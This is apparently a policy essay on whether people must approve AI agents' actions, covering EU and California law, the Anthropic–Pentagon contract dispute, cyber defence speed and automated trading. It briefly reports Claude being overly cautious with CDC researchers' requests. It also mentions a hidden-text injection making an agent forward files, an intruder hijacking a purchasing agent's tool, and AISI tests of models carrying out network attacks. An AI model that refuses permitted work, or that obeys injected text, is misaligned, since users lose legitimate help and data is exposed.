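Private companies in Europe will face a more detailed duty. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job or loan applicants. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

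Article 14 mostly requires a person on the loop, in the terms used for the wholesaler. A bank could let its software score thousands of loan applicants without an employee approving each score, as long as a trained employee could override it. European data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, with some exceptions.

Article 14 is much stricter about identifying people at a distance, for example by matching faces from a camera in a railway station. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Neither OMB nor the Pentagon's weapons directive requires two people to authorize every action. But governments can lift the two-person requirement for police, border and asylum work where the law considers it disproportionate, and the police are the most likely users.

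The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble explains that national security is the member states' responsibility and that international law is a better framework for military AI. It does not give speed as a reason. The exclusion depends on how the AI is used, so if an army lends its surveillance software to a civilian police force, the Act applies to the police's use of it.

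The high-risk duties were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026, for most systems and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Omnibus, in force since July 2026, moved those dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it argued that the technical standards companies needed were late and many national authorities were not ready, and it also wanted to reduce the cost of complying. A job applicant rejected by software in the autumn of 2026 will therefore not have the protection she would have had under the original timetable.

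### State laws that require human review

California went in the other direction when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on September 30, 2026. The act takes effect on July 1, 2027. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer who relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the decision, and may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

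This comes close to human authorization of each action, and it allows the reviewer to refuse. But the law does not define "primarily", so a company may claim that the supervisor's opinion mattered more than the software's score. The reviewer may also use the same data as the software. If a faulty badge reader recorded a warehouse worker as absent for three days, the score and the attendance log will match, just as the fraudulent invoice matched the wholesaler's corrupted record. A careful reviewer would ask the worker's supervisor, which the law permits but does not require.

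SB 947 is narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in October 2025. The earlier bill would have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, and protected contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Newsom objected to the burden on business, criticizing "unfocused notification requirements" for companies using even harmless tools, in a veto message quoted in Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice*. The sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, argued for human review because of AI's "errors, bias, and misjudgments", as ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports. State officials and local prosecutors will enforce the law, so a dismissed worker has someone to complain to, unlike a person who suspects that a federal agency ignored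 OMB's requirements.

California's AB 1979 also bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. An earlier law, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to refuse care as medically unnecessary only if a physician or another qualified health professional makes the decision. These laws will have less effect if federal efforts to override state AI rules succeed.

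### Federal standards for agents

None of the American rules above was written for an agent that pays invoices. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, began to address agents directly in early 2026, when its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations should identify AI agents and control what they may access. The centre invited comments on the paper, which imposed no duties. NIST's standards are generally voluntary unless a regulation or contract requires them.

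"Authorization" could cause confusion because security engineers call an action authorized if the account taking it has the right permissions. If the wholesaler's agent holds a credential that lets it make any payment, the fraudulent $48,000 transfer is authorized in that sense, even though no person approved it. Technical standards can still support human authorization, for example by helping the company build its $5,000 limit into the agent's credential and record who granted it.

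### How often a person must approve an action

The table below sorts the main rules by the kind of human control they require.

| Rule | Main form of control | Must a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, semi-autonomous weapons | An operator selects the targets | Yes, though one approval can cover a group |
| Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapons | Advance approval of the weapon and its use | No |
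| US nuclear policy | Human action to carry out the president's decision | Yes |
| M-25-21 | Oversight chosen by the agency, plus review on appeal | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A person on the loop | Only for remote biometric matches, with exceptions |
| California's SB 947 | A person corroborates a dismissal or disciplinary decision | Yes, if the employer relies primarily on AI |

No rule in the table specifically requires approval of a plan, such as the wholesaler's Friday payment list. None of the six covers the wholesaler's agent, because paying suppliers is neither a use of force nor a decision about somebody's job. The owner would therefore not breach any of these rules if he stopped asking the clerk to approve invoices.

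Existing duties have changed in different directions since 2024. Federal agencies have lighter duties, European companies have more time before theirs begin, and California's employers will have heavier ones from July 2027. A single military argument spreading through civilian policy does not easily explain this pattern. The official reasons for loosening or delay were bureaucracy, cost, slow adoption and late standards, and military decision speed does not appear as a reason in any of the civilian texts.

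Officials do not always write down their real reasons, and people who had absorbed the Pentagon's sense of urgency might describe it as a dislike of bureaucracy. But OMB loosened its rules nine months before Hegseth issued his AI strategy and fourteen months before NSPM-11, so neither document can have caused the change, although older military arguments could have. The Pentagon also left its own human-judgment clause almost untouched in 2023, despite years of talk about machine speed. The clause may have survived partly because it is so vague that a commander in a hurry can usually comply with it.

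## How defence policy could reach civilian AI systems

Spillover occurs when arguments or requirements made for defence change civilian rules or practice, which could weaken human approval of AI actions. Confinement means that those arguments and requirements stay within defence. Human approval in civilian systems could also weaken for unrelated reasons, such as staff shortages, high costs or convenience. Each of these three explanations predicts a different time, place and wording for any change.

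| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Civilian approval weakens after defence arguments or contract terms change | Civilian texts mention adversaries or decision advantage, or copy defence clauses | First in agencies and firms with defence business |
| Confinement | Defence practice changes and civilian practice does not follow | Defence terms stay in defence texts | Weapons, intelligence and other national security systems |
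| Separate causes | Civilian approval weakens when budgets shrink, queues grow or models improve | Cost, backlog, service and convenience | Wherever volume is high and errors are cheap, including firms with no link to the Pentagon |

The military argument for speed could stay within the Pentagon while civilian firms drop human approval for other reasons. A wholesaler, for example, might stop asking its clerk to approve invoices because her time is expensive.

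Timing is the weakest of the three tests, since a better model might tempt military and civilian users to drop human approval at the same time. Wording is more useful, although an official may use the language of a race to justify a policy she already wanted. Place is probably the best test, because spillover explains very little if a Danish bookkeeping firm with no military customers drops approval as readily as a Pentagon supplier does.

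### How a security argument spreads

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described one way such an argument can spread, which they called securitization. Somebody with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as the state, and claims that it justifies measures outside normal politics. The claim is only a "securitizing move" until the relevant audience accepts it. For example, a minister who calls a fishing dispute a threat to the nation has made the move, but if parliament rejects her claim, the dispute remains within normal politics.

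Under the theory, an official seeking to suspend human approval would warn that a rival's AI endangers the country and that ordinary safeguards take too much time. Agency heads, legislators or judges would then agree to suspend those safeguards. Of these steps, the public White House texts contain only the warning about rivals. Security arguments can also favor human involvement, as they did when American officials promised to keep people involved in decisions about nuclear weapons.

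In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes cooperation and open discussion of AI harder. They also argued that if a real race follows, competitors have a reason to skimp on safety, and the winner might gain dangerous power. They did not investigate whether any company or government had dropped a safeguard.

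The word "race" helps explain how military language about speed could move from defence to other subjects. People can apply it to intercepting a missile, building a chip factory or regulating employers in California, though a few seconds of delay matter only in the first case.

### The vendor clause and the Anthropic dispute

Contracts are a more concrete route, because the Pentagon and civilian agencies buy AI from some of the same companies. In NSPM-11, the White House told the national security enterprise to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The enterprise includes the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security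 systems or serves "a national security role". A mostly civilian department could therefore need such a clause in contracts for one of its offices.

The clause adds an approval step to a memorandum that otherwise emphasizes speed. Suppose a company discovers that hidden text in a document can make its agent forward files. It could immediately fix the version it sells to accountants, but it would have to wait for an official's approval before making a material change to the military version.

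Agency heads who need the services of a company that has repeatedly acted against the policy may exempt it for up to a year at a time. They must report each exemption to two White House advisers within 30 days.

Trump signed NSPM-11 three months after a public fight over how much control an AI company should keep. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The fullest official account is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* follows a parallel case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The table combines information from both sources.

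| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Pentagon signs a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million |
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon tells Anthropic to drop its usage limits and accept "all lawful uses" |
| February 24, 2026 | Hegseth gives the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree |
| February 26 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refuses |
| February 27 | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth bars military contractors from any business with the company |
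| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| March 26 | Judge Lin temporarily blocks these measures |
| August 27 | She rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit upholds a designation under a different statute |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also thought AI had made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not anticipate. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

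Hegseth called Amodei's concerns "understandable" but told him that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. His under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote a four-page memorandum to justify the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation and complained that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

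That complaint is the closest the dispute came to the argument that approval takes too long. Michael later said that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits. If Michael's account is right, his objection was reasonable, because an officer under attack shouldn't have to wait for a software company's permission. But an official can object to needing a company's approval and still want the officer to approve a strike herself.

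Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare would also have kept a person involved in some decisions to use force. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses," it would have given up its limit, but Directive 3000.09 would have remained in place.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute's senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not build itself into military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He has a point about accountability, because voters cannot remove Amodei. The same point would apply to a vendor that wanted less human control than the government did.

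Judge Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. She noted that Michael wrote "we are very close here" about a new contract the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a threat. She also stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges disagreed, holding that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) does not require a supplier to have bad intentions, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). They considered it reasonable for Hegseth to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cause deaths. They relied partly on Claude's refusal of some researchers' requests at another agency. Lin had given similar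 refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) little weight, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

The two courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motive. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the D.C. Circuit majority decided that he had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. Both results stand for now because the cases involved different statutes. The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its own contracts under FASCSA, while Lin's permanent injunction still covers the other designation and related actions by other agencies. The government opposed a rehearing on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's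 Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one.

In the terms of securitization theory, Trump and Hegseth presented the same security threat to two audiences. The D.C. Circuit majority largely accepted their claim, but Lin did not, writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check".

The dispute also affected civilian agencies. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, suspended Anthropic's models on a shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Securities and Exchange Commission followed within days. One of Anthropic's partners also switched to a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

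A dispute about weapons and surveillance changed which AI a veterans' agency could use, a documented case of defence policy affecting civilian systems. The dispute did not change who had to approve the AI's actions. For example, if a Treasury clerk had been approving each letter Claude drafted, she could do the same with its replacement.

### Whether military terms change the product civilians buy

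Anthropic met its military customers' needs with Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security users. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones even before the dispute. In January 2026, the Pentagon's version of the usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The commercial version of Claude had safeguards that could detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see, and could not intervene.

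One company therefore had looser terms for military customers and stricter ones for commercial customers, as we would expect if the effects of defence policy were confined to military systems. Anthropic also could not access, alter or shut down Claude Gov once it was in use, according to evidence that the government did not rebut before Judge Lin. The company thus seems to have met much of NSPM-11's vendor clause already, without changing what it sold to civilian customers such as dentists or wholesalers. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates.

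An AI product built separately for the military can also be offered to civilian agencies. In August 2025, Anthropic and GSA announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government, including civilian agencies. A caseworker could then have used models built for national security users, with fewer automatic safeguards, to summarise benefit claims. The agreement does not show that any civilian office let the software act without approval.

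The commercial model was too cautious for the work of the CDC, a civilian agency, so Anthropic helped adapt it to the CDC's "mission and expertise". The reason for loosening the model was civilian, but someone who saw only the result might mistake it for spillover from defence policy.

A military requirement could still affect the civilian product through training. The D.C. Circuit majority thought that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access afterwards. A company that feared exclusion might train all its models to refuse less, especially if maintaining two versions was expensive. The financial pressure could be considerable. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, but Anthropic told the court that the penalties together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because contractors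 would leave too. Nobody in these cases showed that a company had changed its civilian models for this reason.

Even that change would affect human approval only indirectly. Refusing a task is different from waiting for permission, and the company using the agent usually decides when it must wait. If the wholesaler's agent became less inclined to refuse, it might pay an odd-looking invoice that it would once have questioned. The clerk would lose that warning, but the bank would still require a second signature above $5,000.

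Losing the warning matters more when nobody checks an action before the system takes it. Lin listed it as undisputed that a model's errors become riskier when it acts with little or no human supervision, and the Pentagon and Anthropic apparently did not dispute this despite their many other disagreements.

FASCSA might offer a more direct route. It applies to executive agencies generally, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that agencies could now use it against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. For example, an agency might claim that a supplier's AI agent endangers the agency's work by requiring a person's approval before each transfer. This would be a clear case of spillover, but it is hypothetical, and an agency would struggle to explain how delays in travel refunds threatened national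 security.

NSPM-11's vendor clause does not cover ordinary civilian contracts. OMB also works through contract terms, so defence and civilian policy use the same method, but that is weaker evidence of spillover than if they shared a specific contract term.

### The race argument against state AI laws

States have written some of the strongest requirements for human review, so the White House's effort to override state AI laws could affect human authorization of civilian AI agents more than any term in a Pentagon contract. The White House began this effort in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, but also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation.

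Trump went further on December 11, 2025, with Executive Order 14365, which instructed officials to draft legislation for a uniform federal framework that would override conflicting state AI laws, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The order described AI as a race with adversaries. It also objected to a patchwork of state laws on more ordinary grounds, which the National Governors Association's *In Summary* lists as compliance costs, effects on interstate commerce and slower innovation. According to AlgeriaTech's *Washington Draws a Line on State AI Regulation*, Trump also set up a task force under the Attorney General to challenge state laws in court and gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to identify "onerous" ones.

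CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* counts at least two failed attempts in Congress to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, one of them by attaching conditions to federal funds. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so Trump still needed Congress's support.

The proposals he had asked for appeared on March 20, 2026, as the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a short list of recommendations to Congress with no legal force. The White House wanted "a minimally burdensome national standard" and argued that state laws must not work against the national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance".

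The White House proposal does not mention human review. It neither proposes a federal right to have a person check an AI decision nor asks Congress to abolish such rights. The White House also opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI, which would leave any requirement for human review to Congress or to existing regulators, such as those for banks or medicines.

The White House recommended that states not regulate AI development, arguing that development crosses state lines and has "key foreign policy and national security implications". It also recommended that states not "unduly burden" the use of AI for something that would be lawful without it, but gave no national security reason for this second recommendation.

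The recommendation about use is the more serious threat to human review. In most of the United States, a manager may dismiss a warehouse worker without asking anyone to corroborate the manager's judgment. California's SB 947 requires corroboration when the employer relies primarily on software. An employer could argue that the state has burdened the use of AI for something that is lawful without it. California could reply that the burden is not undue, because software can repeat one mistake across thousands of workers before anybody notices.

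Other human-review rules would be more likely to survive. The White House would let states set requirements for their own use of AI, including in law enforcement and public education, so a state could still require a caseworker to approve every benefit decision made with its software. General fraud and consumer protection laws would also survive, and a state might be able to put some human-review duties into such laws.

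The documented effect so far is a campaign against state AI laws that relies partly on describing AI development as a race. Governor Newsom still signed SB 947 six months after the White House published its recommendations. He vetoed the broader bill before Trump issued his order, so the order cannot have caused the veto. The campaign may have discouraged legislators in other states, and a federal statute could have a much larger effect.

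If Congress passes such a statute, it will have weakened civilian approval because of the race argument, without anyone having shown that approval was too slow. A supervisor in Fresno who takes a day to check a dismissal delays that dismissal, but does not slow the training of a new model or give China's army more time to act.

### Civilian rules in national security systems

The clearest borrowing between the two sets of rules went from civilian government to defence. Biden wanted his Framework to match OMB's civilian policies, and OMB had issued M-24-10 in March 2024, seven months before the Framework. Both documents contain a waiver for safeguards that impede critical operations. The waiver sounds military, and if the Framework had come first, it would look like evidence that defence urgency had spread to civilian agencies.

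The term "high-impact" may have moved in the other direction, from the Framework to OMB. The Framework used it in October 2024, six months before OMB adopted it. However, a Senate bill had used a similar term in 2023, so OMB could have arrived at the term without the Framework. Adopting the term also did not bring in any argument about speed.

In NSPM-11, Trump again borrowed from civilian policy by asking for consistency with M-25-21. This could extend OMB's looser civilian approach to intelligence work. An agency that flags travellers, for example, might be freer to choose its own form of oversight. The effect depends on a policy whose contents are not yet clear.

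The technology also mostly moves from civilian to military use. Trump told the national security agencies to close the gap between the models the public can use and those available to their own staff. If software companies start selling agents that act without asking by default, because customers such as wholesalers want to save their clerks' time, an army supply office that buys one could get the same default.

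## Cyber defence and other civilian work that outpaces human approval

The military argument for speed applies better to cyber defence than to any other civilian work. A hospital or water utility can have a real opponent inside its network, who may gain from every minute the staff spend deciding what to do. Robert Work used cyberattacks as an example in 2015, and the Cipher Brief essay relied on them more heavily.

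Officials now give civilian organisations similar advice. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that adversaries were using AI "to move faster and more effectively" and wrote that defenders "must do the same" (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). They also argued that responding faster reduces the cost of an incident.

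### How fast attackers move

Security companies measure "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first system they enter to another on the same network. Cleaning up one laptop takes much less work than cleaning up a whole network, so defenders want to act within that time.

CrowdStrike, a large security company, puts the average breakout time for criminal groups in 2025 at 29 minutes. It says this is 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. CyberScoop reports that the fastest case took 27 seconds, compared with 51 seconds a year earlier. A second company, ReliaQuest, found an average of 34 minutes and a record of four minutes among its own customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*. The fastest theft of data took six minutes, down from almost four and a half hours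 in 2024.

The two averages are close, but both companies sell faster defence, so they have a reason to publicise fast attacks. The record times are weaker evidence because each depends on a single case. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, describes the same trend without giving times. Its *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) warns that AI shortens the gap between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack.

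An analyst at her desk can do a lot in 29 minutes, so the case for acting without her depends on attacks that are much faster than average and attacks that come while she is asleep.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how much of an attack a model can carry out without a person. It gives models a set of hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

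In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. At the slower rate, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in a year, and at the faster rate to just over an hour and a half. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI wrote in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it could not yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, each of at least eight hours, on every attempt, so the test had become too easy to measure it properly.

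AISI also runs two simulated attacks on small company networks. One is a 32-step attack, which Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also finished the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. The models started with access to the networks, which had no active defences, so a hospital with a competent security team would be a harder target.

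These are measurements of autonomy, not of how long an attack takes. They still matter for the speed argument because human attackers sleep, hesitate and wait for instructions. A criminal group that hands more of the work to a model has fewer of these delays, which leaves defenders less time to respond.

### One intrusion at a hospital

An intruder signs in to a hospital payroll clerk's laptop at 3:00 on a Sunday morning. (The hospital and its figures are invented.) Security software flags the sign-in at 3:02, because the clerk has never worked at that hour, and phones the analyst on call. She needs ten minutes to wake up and log on and another fifteen to read the alerts, so she is ready to disconnect the laptop at 3:27. An intruder of average speed would move to another system at 3:29. She would be too late if the intruder were slightly faster, or if she had to find a supervisor first.

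The hospital could instead authorize the software in advance to isolate an office laptop and revoke the credential the intruder used. The software would do both at 3:02. If the clerk was just finishing the payroll late, she would call the help desk and be working again within half an hour.

Other responses are harder to take back:

| Response | If it was a mistake | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
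| Isolate one office laptop | Reconnect it | Software, under a rule set in advance |
| Revoke an office worker's credential | Issue a new one | Software, under a rule set in advance |
| Disconnect the medication system | Reconnect it, but patients may have missed doses | A person |
| Restore a database from backup | Recent records may be gone | A person |
| Delete logs | The evidence is gone | A person |

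A hospital that writes such rules has to consider whether it can undo the consequences of an action as well as the action itself. Disconnecting the medication system is reversible in the sense that one command reconnects it, but a patient may miss a dose in the meantime.

False alarms make the difference larger. Suppose that one alert in a hundred is a real intrusion, that a 25-minute wait lets a third of real intruders spread, and that each spread costs $300,000. Waiting then costs an average of $1,000 per alert. Wrongly isolating the laptop costs about $40 in lost work, so even a perfect reviewer would save less than $40 per alert, which doesn't justify the wait. Wrongly disconnecting the medication system might cost $20,000, so a reviewer who caught only half of the false alarms would save about $9,900 per alert. That would justify the wait even if the delay there cost five times as much.

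Small reversible actions can also add up to a large one. If a faulty detection rule isolates 600 laptops, it has nearly shut down the hospital. The rule needs a limit, such as ten machines an hour, after which the software has to wake someone. The wholesaler's daily limit on payments serves the same purpose.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024 shows how badly fast cyber defence can go wrong. The company sent its customers a faulty update meant to help its software recognise new threats, and it sent the update quickly because threats change quickly. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update was very hard to reverse in practice because many of those computers had to be repaired by hand.

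Once the software has contained the intruder, the hospital's analyst can spend an hour finding out which records are damaged before she restores anything, and she can ask the pharmacy which systems it cannot do without. The software's automatic action at 3:02 gives her more time for the decisions that need her. US Northern Command officials made much the same claim about their planning software.

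### Bill English's rules of engagement

Bill English described this kind of arrangement at a conference in April 2026. He is chief information officer and chief AI officer at the General Services Administration's inspector general's office, a civilian watchdog. "It's about speed versus control," he said, according to MeriTalk. People used to evaluate a threat, request authorization and then act, but MeriTalk reported that this model no longer holds with AI operating at machine speed.

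English wanted organisations to define "rules of engagement" in advance for what systems may do by themselves and when a person must oversee them. He asked what executives could decide beforehand "so that I don't have to get woken up at three in the morning".

Of the civilian officials in this account, English comes closest to the Pentagon's language. But "no longer holds" is the reporter's paraphrase, and English may have meant something milder. He was recommending pre-authorization, in the sense used for the wholesaler, rather than removing people altogether, since his rules would also specify when human oversight is required.

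Security testers have for years used "rules of engagement" to mean the agreed limits of a test, so English could have picked up the phrase from his own profession rather than from the armed forces, which use it for orders about when troops may fire. He justified his rules partly by the speed of attacks and partly by the fact that staff have to sleep. A hospital with three analysts on rotating night shifts would need the rules less, but it would still need them against an intruder who spreads in 27 seconds.

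Other speakers were more cautious. Omar Chaudhry of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, wanted networks divided into segments so that a runaway process could not spread. The moderator, Gary Barlet of Illumio, the security company that hosted the event, called fully autonomous systems a "scary thought". English himself compared security controls to the brakes on a Formula One car, which let the driver go faster over a whole season.

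At a later event, also reported by MeriTalk, English argued that AI is changing too quickly for agencies to rely on annual security assessments alone. This argument is about how often people review a system. An agency could review its systems every week and still require a person to approve the systems' actions.

### The national cyber strategy and the guidance on agents

On March 6, 2026, the White House published *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, which repeatedly uses words such as "swiftly" and "rapidly". In it, the White House promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" to expand "network defense and disruption", and complained that cyber rules could become "a costly checklist that delays preparedness, action, and response".

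That last phrase comes close to decision speed, because a slow response hurts the hospital. But the checklist is regulation of private companies, and the White House did not mention an analyst's approval. The strategy does not use the term "machine speed" or require a person to approve what an agent does. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier government policy.

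The missing clause matters more for "disruption" than for defence. An agent that isolates the hospital's own laptop can cause only limited harm, but one that disrupts an adversary's network may damage computers whose owners it has misidentified, and nobody at the hospital could repair that damage. The White House mentioned both activities in the same sentence without saying how much human control each needs.

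In June 2026 Trump also signed an executive order that told agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems, Department of War systems and civilian federal systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Military and civilian agencies face many of the same intruders, so it makes sense to set their cyber defence priorities together. That also makes cyber defence the most likely place for civilian agencies to adopt a military habit.

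The detailed guidance points the other way. CISA (2026) announced a joint guide to AI agents on May 1, 2026, six days before the date in the IBM Center's roundup. The authors include the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, and cyber agencies from the other Five Eyes countries. In Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), they advise organisations to:

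- prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without a person's prior approval
- let designers or operators decide when approval is necessary, and never the agent
- require approval where mistakes are expensive, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records
- hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it
- classify actions by their likely impact and by how easily somebody can reverse them

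The guide calls for a fairly strong form of human authorization, and the NSA, a Pentagon agency, helped write it for civilian firms as well as government. The NSA's involvement suggests that defence institutions do not only spread impatience with human approval. However, the guide is advice, and companies are not legally required to follow it.

The agencies warn that an agent's work "can outpace human monitoring capability", so that mistakes or malicious behaviour go unnoticed. The Cipher Brief essayist concluded from the same problem that people should step aside in cyber defence. The agencies instead tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to put reversibility ahead of "efficiency gains" until standards improve.

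One of their invented examples closely resembles the wholesaler's case. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction". An intruder who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then approve payments, and the logs look normal because the payments come from a trusted agent. The organisation gave up control for convenience, with no opponent forcing it to hurry.

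Their advice is harder to follow in cyber defence. They want agents to stop and ask a person when uncertain, but stopping is safe only if nothing gets worse in the meantime. The advice is sensible for an agent that pays invoices, but at the hospital, a defensive agent that stops at 3:02 leaves the intruder free to carry on.

ASD's separate guide to AI in cyber defence handles this better. It suggests using AI to carry out several response plans "at machine speed" during simultaneous incidents, with people overseeing high-impact decisions. ASD calls that oversight "especially critical" in AI-driven attacks, which is almost the opposite of the military argument. The guide would limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", and have a person approve destructive or irreversible changes, such as rolling back data.

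The hospital's rule for office laptops meets all three conditions. But ASD also recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions", and disconnecting a laptop changes its state. Read literally, this recommendation would again require the analyst to approve the disconnection from her phone at 3:02. ASD probably had larger changes in mind, and the two recommendations are consistent if the hospital's advance rule counts as the approval, though a cautious lawyer might read them differently.

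ASD has kept to this position. On July 24, after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still described agents as a potential "force multiplier for cyber defenders" and recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told individuals to keep a person in the loop to review, approve and monitor what their agents do. Individuals at home, unlike hospitals, rarely need an agent to act before they can review the action.

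### Automated trading

Stock traders once approved every purchase and sale themselves. By 2010, long before AI agents became a concern, computers were sending and cancelling orders in fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each one. Trading firms wanted speed because they were competing for profit and whoever reached a good price first got it, so they did not need an argument about China or the OODA loop to justify giving up human approval.

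The weaknesses became obvious in the flash crash of May 6, 2010. The two main American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, described the crash in a joint report that September. The market was already nervous when an investment firm used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. As other computers traded the same contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster.

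The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell almost 1,000 points, about 9%, then recovered most of the loss within the hour. Some shares in large companies traded for a cent. A person had authorized the sale in advance as a class of actions, but the limits that mattered most that afternoon, on price and time, were missing.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and began to recover. The pause was far too short for an investment committee to meet, but long enough for buyers, many of them also using computers, to come back. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices that were clearly wrong. Cancellation works for trades because they are entries in a ledger, but it would not help a patient who had missed a dose.

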